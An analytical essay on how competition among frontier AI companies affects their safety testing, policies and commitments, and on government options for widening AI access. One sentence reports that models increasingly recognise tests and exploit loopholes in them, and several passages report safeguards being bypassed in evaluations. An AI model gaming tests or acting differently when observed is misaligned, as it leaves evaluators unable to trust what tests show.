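Since 2023, some leading AI companies have shortened their safety tests and loosened their safety commitments, and several people involved have blamed competition. Over the same period, these companies also built stronger safeguards and published more about the risks. Most of the known cases of rushing happened when one rich company was trying to beat another. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 also made the leading companies hurry, but no state-backed newcomer outside China appears to have had that effect.

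In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Outside experts mostly agree. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The experts rated competition between developers or states as the most severe, tied with dangerous capabilities, and on average gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They thought practical countermeasures could reduce this to 10% or less. They were less hopeful about concentration of power, which could get worse with fewer developers. But these are opinions, and companies' behaviour is better evidence.

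### Policies that depend on what rivals do

A company's safety policy lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it needs before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Four large developers have policies that make their own safeguards depend partly on what others do.

| Company | Date of the wording | What the company may do |
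|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Make its own adoption of the safeguards depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | Continue developing a dangerous model unless it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack |
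| OpenAI | April 2025 | Adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a much narrower exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state recklessly scaling up AI. In February 2026 the company went further than in 2024 and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards weren't ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

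OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The reasoning behind all these clauses is that a second dangerous model adds little harm if the first is already available. That is sensible for one company, but if five companies reason this way, the least careful of them can set the standard for the rest. This can happen especially easily with open weights, because nobody can withdraw the dangerous model after its release. The careless developer only has to pass the danger threshold, whatever its rank, and it may do so a year after the leaders. So an entrant too far behind to affect how fast the leaders go could still give them a reason to weaken their safeguards.

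This hasn't clearly happened yet. No company appears to have announced that it lowered a particular safeguard under one of these clauses.

### Less time for testing

The best-known reports of rushed testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests through in about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test new models, whereas one person who tested GPT-4 had been given six months. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure.

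Both reports relied largely on unnamed insiders. OpenAI said the GPT-4o launch had been stressful but that it hadn't cut corners. It also said automation had since made its tests more efficient.

Spending six months on testing was easier in 2023, when GPT-4 had a long lead. First place now rarely lasts much more than three months, so the lead could change twice before a developer finished a six-month test and released its model. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, with smaller updates in between. GPT-5.2 Pro came out four months after GPT-5, GPT-5.4 about three months later, and GPT-5.6 Sol about four months after that.

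Developers can release models more often without racing, because post-training lets them improve a model without repeating its initial training. A small update may also need less testing than a new model. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers now learn less from a test of the same length.

Politics also affects testing times. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the voluntary review lasts 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version, and quotes Politico describing the change as a victory for the industry. A 90-day review would take up most of the time that a top model now typically stays in first place. But companies would lobby for a shorter review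 even if only two of them were competing.

Testing time is a poor measure of how much a company invests in safety overall. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give a new team working on the control of very powerful AI a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote that it had struggled to get compute and that safety had become a lower priority than products at OpenAI. He didn't single out a rival in his complaint.

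### How the leaders and followers score

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has independent experts grade companies on their safety practices. The table gives the overall grades from two editions of its AI Safety Index.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
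| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu (Z AI) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | not graded | D− |

Four companies' grades rose and none fell while the number of developers was growing. But five months is a short period, and the grades depend partly on how much companies disclose, so a company can improve its grade by publishing a policy it already had.

The difference between the top three and the others is larger than any change over time. On the usual four-point scale, the top three averaged about 2.2 in December, while all eight averaged 1.4. Adding followers therefore lowers the industry's average even if no leader becomes less careful. This matters if the danger comes from the most careless developer, as in Polborn's model.

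Openness doesn't fully explain the low grades. xAI got one even though it kept its best models closed at release and had plenty of money. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish, and added one the next month. xAI had also reached the frontier faster than any other newcomer, so its case fits the worry that entrants save time by doing less safety work. But Meta, which has been a large developer for much longer, got the same grade.

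### Safeguards on open and closed models

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common trick to get around the models' training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Bias in the choice of tests would not easily explain such a large difference, even though CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to win customers abroad.

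The DeepSeek models were both open-weight and Chinese, so the comparison doesn't separate the two factors. A developer can train an open model to refuse as firmly as a closed one, and OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss. But users who have the weights can train the refusals away. They can also leave out the filters that a closed service runs on its own computers, and they have no account that the developer could suspend.

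Closed models' safeguards have improved. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but getting around those against biological misuse took its experts about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Competition was intense in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues report that several companies still added safeguards to new models that year after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

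Open-weight entrants probably affect the risk of this kind of misuse more by releasing their own models than by changing how the leading companies behave. If open models trail by six months, an ability that a leading company guards well in January may be available without effective safeguards in July. Halving that lag would halve the time the company's safeguards give others to prepare defences, even if the company changed nothing.

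### When competition pays for safety

Some people at the leading companies argue that competition can also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy each other's good practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

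This account is plausible, since researchers are scarce and many care about safety. But Amodei runs the company it makes look good, and he gives no figures. He concedes that setting an example works best for the leading company, and that a company that is ahead speeds up the whole field.

Customers give AI companies another reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider whose customers are companies that compete with each other. A customer loses money or reputation when the AI it uses causes a safety accident, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. Both the provider and its customers can pay for extra safety training, which reduces accidents.

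A small example shows how competition affects the customers' choice. With two companies, Tsoy's formulas give

profit before safety spending = M × q²

q = (2 − γ − 2 × own cost + γ × rival's cost)/(4 − γ²)

Here M is the size of the market, q is the company's sales per consumer, and γ (gamma) measures how similar the two products are. Take M = 1,000, γ = 0.8 and a cost of 0.5 per unit for both companies. Suppose safety training costs 8 and would reduce accidents enough to lower a company's cost per unit to 0.45.

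| Who pays for safety training | Company A's profit | Company B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| A only | 35.4 | 27.8 |
| Both | 30.6 | 30.6 |

Each company earns more by paying for the training, whether or not its rival does, because safer products win customers from the rival. Yet both would earn more if neither paid than if both did. This competition is as wasteful for the companies as the patent races in the earlier models, but it reduces accidents.

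The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. Its safety training helps all its customers, but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety raises investment, but that a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

These results don't show that an extra frontier developer would make the others safer, because Tsoy's main model has only one provider. They apply better to companies that build products on someone else's AI model, which are most of the companies that cheap compute and open weights create. More competition among those companies should mean fewer of the failures that their customers notice. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, whose harm would fall mostly on other people. An open-weight developer may also have less reason to invest than Tsoy's provider,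 since many companies that use its model pay it nothing.

Anthropic, which has one of the two best safety grades, has also done very well commercially. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes it as currently winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. So a fairly large effort on safety doesn't have to ruin a developer. But Anthropic's success doesn't prove that customers pay for that effort, because its models were also among the most capable.

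### Audits without a speed limit

The companies' main joint response to the pressure came on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including in cybersecurity and biology.
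2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It has no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same time and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

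Audits could still reduce the danger by finding problems that a company had missed. Based on Gan's race model, faster development might cancel part of the gain. In Gan's illustrative scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept their speed. But they respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the chance falls only to 66%.

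The accord also covers only a few companies. No Chinese developer signed it, nor did any developer backed by the Korean, Indian or Japanese programmes. Entrants outside the accord gain a small advantage unless signing places no real burden on companies, in which case the audits probably aren't very demanding.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress and promised outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Karpf notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

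On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. This reassignment is better evidence of safety investment than a policy document, because those employees could have been speeding up the next model.

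The six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI, because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during it and other companies carry on as before. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

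Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The Swedish mathematician Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Even with six more model generations, which Häggström treats as an optimistic assumption, the waits would total only 84 days.

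The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In their simulations, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei recommends for the industry delayed it by 126 days, less than the extra year or two he had hoped for.

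So a leading company can slow down on its own, at least briefly, even with several close rivals. Anthropic had the top-ranked model that month, which made the decision easier. Even so, six weeks is about half the time a model now tends to stay in first place.

### Whose releases do the leaders react to?

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a newcomer changing a leader's behaviour. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red". The *New York Times* reported in January 2023 that Google planned to speed up its reviews of new AI products and reconsider how much risk it would accept. OpenAI was new to Google's market, but it had years of experience training models and large investments from Microsoft, and few recipients of compute grants have either.

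The best evidence that an open-weight developer has made leading AI companies hurry comes from the reactions to DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. A week later, Altman wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) mentions reports that Meta set up engineering "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's methods. Neither reaction shows that the company spent less on safety. OpenAI also responded with an open-weight model of its own, gpt-oss, and Altman postponed its release that summer to allow more safety tests.

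Amodei's explanation of the November delay suggests how leaders see their competitors. He calls six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On this view, American rivals determine how much a company loses by a short delay, while Chinese rivals limit how long all the American companies could slow down together. Many of the Chinese developers publish their weights and have had state support. Subsidised developers in Korea, India, Japan and Switzerland are not part of this reasoning, and no leader appears to have changed a release date or a safety test because of them.

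However, companies' statements about their rivals are weak evidence that competition weakened safety work. Arbel and Tokson point out that a race can put real pressure on developers or give them a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. A company that wants to save money on testing will find it easier to blame a competitor than to admit its motive.

Timing doesn't show whether new rivals weakened safety work either. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the same day Trump took office and rescinded an order by Biden that had required developers to report some safety information. OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April, the month of the *Financial Times* report on shorter tests. R1, the change of government and OpenAI's need to justify ever larger investments could each have contributed. The rushed tests of GPT-4o and Anthropic's 2024 clause came before R1, so R1 can't have caused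 them.

Rising capability also makes the comparison harder, because it gives companies reasons both to hurry and to take more care. A study modeled on Becker and Milbourn's work on credit ratings could compare a company's tests in areas where a strong rival had just appeared, such as coding, with its tests in areas where none had. Researchers would need to know when each test began and ended and how many people worked on it, but companies rarely publish those details.

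## Can governments widen access without adding to the race?

Governments can get most of the benefits of wider access without creating another frontier developer. Lower prices, a choice of suppliers and outside scrutiny depend mainly on who can use, adapt and test good models, and governments can fund all three. It is harder to deal with the concentrated power of a few companies that control the most capable systems. A country can either build an independent rival or regulate those companies much more strictly.

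### The case for more developers

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), written for the Georgetown research centre CSET, makes the fullest argument for competition. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published in July 2026, makes a similar case for business. Its 25 signatories include Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Many of the signatories gain from cheap models because they sell chips, cloud services or software that uses AI.

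Lower prices are the most familiar part of the case. With N firms in the fixed-cost market described earlier, the price settles at N/(N − 1) times the running cost. Going from two firms to three therefore cuts prices by 25%, but going from four to five cuts them by only about 6%. A new firm can also lower prices without being at the frontier, as followers with free models have already done.

The letter also argues that customers who depend on a few closed models risk getting locked in, and that each of those models is a single point of failure. A hospital that can switch models is safer than one that can't, but a second supplier is less of a backup if it rents its chips from the same cloud company as the first.

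Corrigan's main concern is variety. Large firms tend to improve what they already sell, while small ones have more reason to try something disruptive. Corrigan fears a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers build nearly identical systems with the same blind spots. He thinks American firms' shared focus on ever-larger language models left the United States open to surprises like DeepSeek. However, entrants add variety only if they try something different, and most national model programmes pay for more large language models, while many entrants build on the same open weights.

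Corrigan's best historical example is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. Bell Labs invented the answering machine, but AT&T kept it off the market for fear of harming its telephone business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents for free. Follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, much of it from small and medium-sized companies. The settlement widened access to AT&T's inventions without creating a rival to its telephone monopoly. A government would be doing roughly the same if it paid for access to AI models instead of for a new frontier developer.

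Wider access alone doesn't address concerns about concentrated power. Corrigan warns that companies which control computing, data, models and distribution can pick the winners in the rest of the AI market. They could also resist regulation more easily, because a government that runs its services on two companies' models can't credibly threaten to stop using them. Open-weight models help, but only as long as someone keeps publishing good ones.

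### Would a few developers be safer?

A small group of frontier competitors is easier to supervise. Regulators of frontier training could focus on the world's five to ten biggest companies, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The results of the AI race models also mostly favour a small group.

There are several good replies. Two companies are enough for a race, and most of the known cases of rushed work came from rivalry between rich companies. The Nvidia letter adds that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. Thieves can also increase the number of groups with a frontier model by stealing one. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee from stealing a model.

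These replies show that having few developers isn't enough for safety, but not that having more would be safer. Outside scrutiny requires access for testers, which a regulator can order without adding a developer.

A small group can also cooperate against the public. Suppose several companies agree to keep prices high and share a profit of 100 a year. With four companies, each gets 25. A company that undercuts the others could take almost the whole 100 for a year, but the agreement would then collapse and nobody would profit. Keeping to the agreement pays if the company values a dollar next year at 75 cents or more today. With eight companies, the threshold is 87.5 cents. If interest is 5% and a company sees a 20% chance each year that a breakthrough will overturn the market, it values next year's dollar at about 76 cents. That is enough to sustain the agreement among four companies but not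 among eight.

Having fewer developers also makes it easier for them to agree to slow down for safety. But a group small enough to agree on caution is likely to be small enough to agree on prices too, so a government has to use competition law to control what they agree about.

### The slowdown lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down AI, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The complaint relies on public statements like these, according to *The AI slowdown pact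 is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The court may therefore have to decide whether supportive replies to an essay amount to an agreement.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They object to joint progress that is "slower than competition would otherwise produce". But any agreement that ended a race would fit that description.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Neither Congress nor the administration seems keen. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and the administration described the companies' request as digging a moat, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. However, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports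 that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to protect joint work on security risks.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted a panel of unnamed competition experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities, such as letters telling companies in advance whether a plan is likely to cause legal trouble. One noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another cited a Supreme Court case that a society of engineers lost after defending its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure.

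This suggests that companies could share test methods or incident reports fairly safely, but a joint limit on speed carries much more legal risk. One of the experts preferred regulation in advance. A speed limit set by law would need no agreement between competitors and would also bind newcomers.

### What different kinds of support cost

Governments can provide most kinds of AI support without adding another frontier developer. The table compares seven support designs, with H100 chips priced at $2 an hour and newer B200 chips at $7, about what South Korea paid.

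| Design | What it mainly changes | New contender at the frontier? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s reserved for safety research | Amount of safety work | No | $18 million a year |
| Model grants with safety conditions | Entrants' care | Possibly, as with any grant | $30 million per Korean team for six months |
| Government contracts for using and adapting models | Cost of using AI | No | £180 million in Britain |
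| One joint national project | Number and size of entrants | Possibly one | $3.5 billion in South Korea's plan |
| Allied partnership | Number of developers at the frontier | One at first, fewer later | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| An American open-model laboratory with 10,000 B200s | Choice of open models | Probably a follower | $600 million a year |
| Staged release of weights | Time before anyone can download them | No | Little public money, but later access |

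### Computing for safety research

Reserving computing for safety research and evaluation directly affects how much safety work gets done, which is the last step of the argument. Nagar and Eaves justify public computing as support for public goods, which benefit everyone and therefore earn little for their producers. Published safety research fits that description well. Davies and Vipra also list safety research among the work that public AI computers can support effectively.

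A thousand H100s, about a fifth of NAIRR's capacity, would provide 8.8 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 87 projects of 100,000 hours each. A team that lied about its project's purpose couldn't do much harm with one such share, which is about 1/70 of the compute DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. But a team with all 8.8 million hours would have more compute than that training run used, so limiting the hours per project matters more than requiring teams to promise how they will use them.

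Genuine safety research can also make models more capable. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, and it later helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. Reviewers can't prevent this entirely, but they can prioritize work that helps developers less, such as testing for dangerous abilities. In Gan's race model, developers also speed up when safety research improves, though the risk still falls.

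### Grants with conditions

Davies and Vipra recommend exploring conditions on who may use public computing. A government could require grant recipients to get outside testing before release and to report serious incidents promptly. A grant could still create a new competitor, but these conditions could make that competitor more careful, which is most valuable if the danger depends on the least careful developer.

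Grant conditions need a penalty for breaking them. If South Korea held back the second half of a team's chips until the team had passed its tests, skipping the tests would cost the team about $15 million. Tests that took up 5% of the grant would cost about $1.5 million. The penalty wouldn't affect the leading companies or a rich newcomer like xAI in 2023, because they don't need a grant of this size.

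Such a scheme could fail if recipients chose and paid their own testers, because they would look for lenient ones, as the record of credit ratings suggests. A ministry that receives an incident report about its own national champion also has a reason to keep quiet. The duty to report may also end with the grant, although people can keep using the published weights for years.

Conditions are harder to impose after support has been given. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) describes how the United States gave railway companies land and cheap loans from 1862 without protecting small customers. Farmers in towns with a single line could pay twice as much to ship the same weight a short distance as others paid to ship it farther where railways competed. Congress did not create a regulator until 1887. Brookings wants any subsidised AI infrastructure to be open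 to everyone on fair terms. That would prevent a repeat of the railway monopolies, but it could also help a rich newcomer rent enough chips for a frontier training run, so conditions about access can conflict with conditions about safety.

### Paying for use

Britain has started a scheme that mostly avoids adding to the race. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two contracts on 2 December, from a £180 million programme that makes the government an early customer for small British AI companies. The companies keep the intellectual property they create.

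Arondite won £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword won £2 million to run leading open-weight models for the government on British machines over 18 months. It aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output, and it tripled efficiency in earlier work on Isambard-AI.

Neither contract pays for training a general-purpose model. Arondite's work should strengthen the ministry's bargaining position with every supplier, and Doubleword's should make existing models cheaper to use. Even if later contracts went to model developers, £180 million would buy little more than a third of the compute for Grok-3's training run.

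The scheme doesn't make Britain independent, since somebody else still has to train the models. If foreign developers stopped publishing theirs, Doubleword could keep running the old models, but these would fall further behind. Officials may also choose contractors for their nationality and end up paying for products that no private customer wants. That would waste a few million pounds, but it wouldn't speed up the race.

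### One project instead of several

A government that wants its own frontier model could pool its money in a single public project. Pooling reduces the number of entrants but makes it more likely that one of them reaches the frontier. But pooling doesn't help much without a larger budget. At the assumed speeds, a Korean team with 1,000 B200s would need almost 15 years to match the computing used to train Grok-3, and three such teams together would need five. South Korea's planned cluster would need eleven months.

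A government may also pick the wrong team. Motif, which built the best model in the Korean contest, wasn't among the five teams chosen at the start. A ministry that backed only one team in 2025 would almost certainly have missed Motif.

In theory, a cautious public developer can reduce the pressure to race, but one whose next budget depends on its ranking will hurry like a private company. Parliament could guarantee the developer's funding for several years regardless of its ranking and let an independent body decide on releases. Taxpayers might then keep paying for a developer that has failed.

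Belfield proposes pooling on a much larger scale, through a partnership between companies and the governments of the United States and its allies. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally make agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that it could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than a project run by a technology company or a single state. Members would join partly to get access to advanced chips.

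The plan's effect on the number of competitors depends on how far it gets. In October 2026, five developers were near the frontier, four American and one Chinese. A successful pilot would add a sixth. If the partnership then absorbed the four American companies, only the partnership and the Chinese developer would remain. If the companies refused to join, there would still be six competitors, and the allies would have spent a great deal of money to add one.

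Money is another obstacle. Belfield expected that a frontier run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP and require total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if an allied project fully succeeded, it might still be racing a Chinese one, and in some versions of Polborn's model a race is most dangerous with two competitors. A merged project would also concentrate power more than today's market does, so its members would need firm rules on who decides what the models may be used for.

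### American open models as an answer to China

Many Americans want public support for a different kind of developer that publishes models good enough to replace Chinese ones. The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China compare Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which American networks bought because it was cheap and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the chairs want American open-weight developers to receive federal computing and purchase orders from government agencies.

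Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and favors faster innovation by American developers instead.

The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, calls for at least one American laboratory that focuses on open models and has more than 10,000 leading chips (Interconnects, *Towards American Truly Open Models*). With B200s, such a laboratory could do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, over 30 times as much as DeepSeek needed for V4 Pro but only about 7% of a likely frontier run in late 2026. It would have at least five times the computing capacity of the NAIRR pilot, so to supply it the government would have to buy new chips or turn researchers away.

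The obvious objection is that this adds rivals. On its website, the ATOM Project asks for "multiple labs" of this size. American models seem unlikely to replace Chinese ones and leave the total unchanged, as supporters could argue, because Chinese developers earn little from Americans who download their models. Losing those users wouldn't drive them out, and they could also learn from the American models.

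Whether the new laboratories would affect the leaders' speed depends on which model the laboratories try to match. If they had matched the best Chinese open model at the end of October, they would have been 13 points behind Google, too far to threaten it. But the gap between that model and the leader changes, and in July it was much smaller. To limit the risk, the government could pay existing publishers such as Nvidia or Meta to release better models that are still below the frontier. This would cost less than new laboratories, though the government might pay for releases the companies had already planned.

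American open models would reduce dependence on China, but they wouldn't stop misuse. CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, not how far behind they are, and the same test makes sense for American ones. According to the House chairs, Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars. An equally capable American open model would have the same weakness.

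The Nvidia letter replies that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'. That is a good argument for giving defenders access, but doing so doesn't require releasing the weights to everyone on the same day.

### Releasing weights in stages

A developer could give the weights to vetted security teams and researchers first, and publish them some months later if no serious problem has appeared. Glenn, in *Build an American Third-Path for AI*, looks for a similar option between closed services and unrestricted release. A government could make staged release a condition of its support for open models.

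The delay adds no new competitor and slightly slows the followers that build on published weights. If open models trail the leaders by six months, a three-month first stage would give defenders nine months to prepare for an ability that first appeared in a closed model. Start-ups and universities outside the vetted group would wait three months longer for a better free model.

One leak can end the first stage early. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were circulating online. A smaller group of recipients is less likely to leak the weights but also finds fewer problems, and a developer can't tell in advance which recipient will be careless. If a foreign competitor such as Zhipu publishes an equally capable model during the three months, the American delay no longer keeps that ability from attackers.
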